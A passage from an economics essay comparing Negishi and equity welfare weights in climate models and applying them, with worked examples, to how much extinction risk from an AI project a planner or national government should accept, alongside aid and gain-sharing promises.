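A small transfer therefore leaves the weighted total unchanged and a large one lowers it, so the existing distribution always ranks highest. If the rich person gives each poor person $1,000 a year, total utility rises by 0.79, but the Negishi-weighted total falls by 0.016.

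*Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton 2010) describes how modellers find the weights. They first run the model with no trade or transfers between regions and calculate each region's marginal utility in each period. They then fix the weights at the inverse of those values and run the model again.

Negishi proved in 1960 that maximizing a suitably weighted sum of utilities reproduces the outcome of competitive markets. In *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, Lang (2025) lists two further reasons why climate economists adopted these weights. They prevent the model from recommending huge transfers that no government would make, and produce one carbon price for all regions, which minimizes the dollar cost of cutting emissions. Stanton quotes one group of modellers who warned that without the weights climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem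 of underdevelopment".

Nordhaus, who used the weights in the RICE model, made a more modest defence. He wrote that if the distribution of income is unacceptable, the maximization is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling moral force. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* treats this as a defence of the model as a simulation of markets. This defence does not support presenting the model's result as the best policy for the world.

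Stanton's main criticism is that Negishi weights make people's welfare count for more in rich regions, and that most users of the models don't know this. Like most estimates of the social cost of carbon, the models also allow for income differences between generations but not between countries. Stanton suggests publishing results with and without the weights, so that governments can see what difference the weights make.

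Applied to survival, Negishi weights make a year of a poor person's life count for 6% as much as a year of a rich person's, the same ratio as in unweighted dollars. Bressler and Heal show that, in general, the unweighted compensation test is equivalent to maximizing Negishi-weighted welfare.

For a project as large as the $40,000 one, Negishi weights fixed at today's incomes can reverse the planner's preferences. The planner would accept a risk of up to 8.5% if the rich country takes the gain, but only 6.3% if the poor country does, even though the gain would more than triple the consumption of its four people. Their utility rises more than the rich person's would, but their weight of 0.1 more than cancels the difference.

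### A benchmark without transfers

A planner can rule out transfers without using Negishi weights. Lang recommends separating the question of how much each person's welfare matters from the question of which policies are feasible. The planner can then give everyone's welfare equal weight and exclude transfers from the available policies.

In *Utilitarian benchmarks for emissions and pledges promote equity, climate, and development*, Budolfson, Anthoff and colleagues (2021) weigh climate harm across regions while excluding large transfers between them, because no climate negotiation is seriously considering such transfers. They remove the Negishi weights from RICE, set η at 1.5, and let each region have its own carbon price. For comparison, they run the same model with one carbon price everywhere.

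A single price leaves the three poorest regions worse off for decades than they would be with no climate policy, while separate prices leave all three better off. With separate prices, rich regions cut their emissions much faster, the poorest have more time to develop, and global temperature peaks at a lower level. The world can make deeper cuts because the people paying for most of them lose less well-being per dollar.

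Budolfson and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt this plan. They offer it as a benchmark for judging national pledges, or as a starting allocation of emission permits that countries could trade. Rich countries could then emit more than their share only by buying permits from poorer ones.

Lang finds smaller differences between equal weights and Negishi weights. Equal weights raise the best uniform carbon price by about 15%, and they lower cumulative emissions by 21% if prices can vary by region. Equal weights raise the uniform price only if poorer nations would choose a higher price than richer ones. In Lang's simulations, Africa's preferred price is more than twice that of the United States.

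For small AI gains and risks in the two-country world, equity weights raise the acceptable risk exactly when the poor country, deciding for itself, would accept more risk than the rich country would. This restates the earlier rule about shares of gains and losses, and it suggests that asking poor countries how much risk they would accept could be more informative than estimating their shares.

Carbon prices can vary by country, but the risk of extinction from AI is the same for everyone. A utilitarian benchmark for AI could therefore vary only who pays for safety and who receives the gains.

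### Four positions for a national government

A national government doesn't represent the whole world. Anthoff and Tol (2007), in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change*, argue that it shouldn't use a global planner's equity weights. With world-average income as the reference, a European government would value climate damage to its own citizens less than those citizens do. It would also value a death from climate change differently from a death from ordinary air pollution, unless it used equity weights in every policy area.

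They propose four alternatives, all of which value domestic damage at domestic prices. Each is a version of one formula:

carbon cost = home damage + φ × Σ (ω × foreign damage)

Here φ (phi) is how much a foreigner's welfare counts compared with a citizen's, and ω (omega) is the equity weight on a foreigner's dollar.

- **Sovereignty:** the government ignores harm abroad, so φ = 0.
- **Altruism:** it cares somewhat about people abroad, so φ is between 0 and 1, and ω = (home income / foreign income)^η.
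- **Good neighbour:** it takes full responsibility for harm it causes abroad but can't pay for it, so φ = 1, with the same ω.
- **Compensation:** it must pay for the harm in full, so φ = 1 and ω = 1.

Discounting also depends on who bears the loss. An altruist or good neighbour discounts foreign damage using the victims' economic growth, because the victims bear it. A government that pays compensation uses its own country's growth, because its taxpayers bear the cost.

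The table shows the results for η = 1 and a 1% discount on future well-being, in 1995 dollars per tonne of carbon. A tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. For altruism, φ is 0.1.

| Position | United States | Sub-Saharan Africa | Range across 16 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | $0.91 | $0.57 | $0.06 to $7.49 |
| Altruism | $13.35 | $0.92 | $0.58 to $14.66 |
| Good neighbour | $125.27 | $4.02 | $4.02 to $143.92 |
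| Compensation | $33.76 | $18.85 | $8.54 to $33.76 |

For the United States, the good-neighbour figure is almost 140 times the sovereignty figure, although the physical damage is the same. It is about 31 times the African good-neighbour figure, which is the ratio of the two regions' incomes. A rich government that feels guilty about a poor person's loss measures that loss in its own dollars, each of which adds less to welfare than a poor person's dollar.

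Paying compensation costs the United States much less than the good-neighbour figure, because poor people need relatively few dollars to make up for their losses. For sub-Saharan Africa, compensation costs more than the good-neighbour figure, because richer victims are expensive to compensate.

### The same positions on a risky AI project

Each position also gives a risk cutoff for the $40,000 AI project. Suppose the government that decides keeps the whole gain for its own country, and shares it only if it must pay compensation. The rich country's tests are

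- **Sovereignty:** (1 − δ) × 6.69 ≥ 6
- **Altruism:** (1 − δ) × (6.69 + 0.1 × 14.79) ≥ 6 + 0.1 × 14.79
- **Good neighbour:** (1 − δ) × (6.69 + 14.79) ≥ 6 + 14.79

The 14.79 is the total utility of the four poor people. Compensation, by contrast, requires the rich country to pay each of them enough to make the risk acceptable and still be better off itself.

| Position | Rich country decides and gains | Poor country decides and gains |
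|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | 10.4% | 25.3% |
| Altruism (φ = 0.1) | 8.5% | 24.6% |
| Good neighbour | 3.2% | 19.4% |
| Compensation | 9.1% | 9.1% |

As with carbon, the good-neighbour position is the most demanding for the rich country, and compensation is the most demanding for the poor one. The good-neighbour cutoffs equal those of a planner who gives everyone equal weight, because all the gain stays at home. The altruist's cutoff of 8.5% equals the Negishi planner's because, with η at 1 and a tenfold income gap, poor foreigners get the same weight under Negishi weighting as they would from a rich government that cared about them a tenth as much as about its own citizens.

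The compensation cutoff is the same in both columns because the payments redistribute the gain. At that 9.1% risk, however, the rich country would owe each poor person only about $1,790 a year, or $7,150 in all, while the poor country would owe the one rich person about $32,850. A rule that everyone must pay for the risks they impose therefore makes taking risks cheap for rich countries and nearly unaffordable for poor ones, even though it sounds even-handed.

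In a summary of the published paper, Anthoff and Tol (2010) say that a treaty making countries liable for climate damage would probably cut emissions more than a treaty on emissions. Liability could also work for AI disasters that leave survivors, though not for extinction.

Of the four positions, good neighbour seems the right default for a rich government that expects to pay nothing. Counting foreigners for less is hard to justify when the government itself puts them in danger. If the government does pay, the higher compensation cutoff becomes defensible, though the poor country should have a say in whether the payment is enough.

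### Aid as an alternative to risk

The case for weights can also be used to argue against AI. If extra income for poor people justifies some risk of extinction, rich countries could provide the same income through aid without that risk.

Suppose an AI project would give each of the four poor people $100 a year and the rich person nothing. A planner who counts everyone equally would accept a 0.47% risk of extinction for it. But the rich person could give them the same $400 a year, which is 1% of the rich person's consumption. A planner who could arrange this transfer should reject the AI project at any risk above 0.05%. The cutoff falls about tenfold because the transfer gives the poor the same benefit, so the AI project's only advantage is saving the rich person $400 a year.

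High-income countries could afford enough aid to match moderate gains from AI. In the high case of the IMF projections, AI would raise the output of developing countries other than China by very roughly $650 billion a year after ten years. Matching that with aid would cost high-income countries about 1% of their output, or a little over a fifth of what they would gain from AI. It would take nearly four times as much aid as they gave in 2025.

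The comparison with 2026 is even less favourable to AI. Fan and Nguyen's estimate implies that AI saved people in middle- and low-income countries time worth about $110 billion a year. Aid was larger, and the 2025 cut removed about $50 billion of it, nearly half the value of the time AI saved.

Aid can't replace much larger gains. To match an AI project that gave each poor person an extra $10,000 a year, the rich person would have to give away everything. Complete equality would add only $7,200 each. If complete equality is the alternative, the risk cutoff for the $40,000 project favouring the poor country falls from 19.4% to 8.4%, so a substantial risk can still be worth taking. Aid also can't buy a treatment that nobody has invented, which matters for Bostrom's argument about longer lives.

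Otterstedt and De Fraia report that donors are delivering the remaining aid less effectively, and UZA reports that loans are gradually replacing grants. Cheap AI tutoring or medical advice might reach people donors have neglected.

The strength of the objection depends on who makes the decision. An outside analyst can reasonably take low aid as given and ask whether AI would still help, but a rich country's government can't, because it sets its own aid budget. If it justifies a risk to everyone by citing benefits to the world's poor while cutting their aid, it is asking them to risk their lives for something it could have given them safely.

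### Promises to share AI's gains

A rich country could instead promise to share AI's gains with poorer ones. Suppose the rich country would receive the whole $40,000 but promises a fifth of it, or $2,000 a year for each poor person. If it keeps the promise, the rich person consumes $72,000 and each poor person $6,000. Total utility is then 6.59 + 4 × 4.10, or 23.00, so the cutoff is

δ* = 1 − 20.79 / 23.00 = 9.6%

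That is three times the 3.2% that applies without sharing. But the full increase depends on the rich country being certain to pay.

| Chance that the rich country pays | Planner's cutoff | Highest risk a poor person would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 9.6% | 9.9% |

A promise to pay that nobody can enforce may be worth nothing, because once AI has succeeded and the danger has passed, the rich country is better off keeping the money. If everyone expects this, the chance of payment is zero and the cutoff stays at 3.2%. An analyst who assumed the promise would be kept would approve three times as much risk as the real distribution justifies.

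The rich country might still pay out of generosity, which becomes easier as it grows richer. A government that gives foreigners a tenth of the weight of its own citizens would transfer nothing at today's incomes, but after the AI project it would give away about $11,400 a year. That transfer would leave everyone with the same percentage gain and raise the planner's cutoff to 11.5%. Assuming such generosity is risky, because several rich countries cut their aid in 2025.

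Payment is more certain if the commitment takes effect before the launch. The best-known proposal of this kind is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford published in 2020. Under it, AI companies would make a legally binding promise to give away a large part of their profits if those profits became extremely large relative to the world economy. Companies might agree because the promise costs them almost nothing unless their profits reach that size. But a promise to benefit humanity in general doesn't guarantee poor countries any particular share.

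Ownership may be harder to take back than a pledge. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received about 26% of the company and announced an initial $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks. A fund could hold shares for poor countries in the same way, with a charter that entitles those countries to the dividends.

Public proposals have been much smaller than the binding transfer in the example, which gives each poor person half a year's present income every year. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to build AI skills and computing capacity in developing countries. That is less than 2% of the aid that donors gave in 2025, and it comes to a one-time total of less than 50 cents for each person outside Europe and Northern America.
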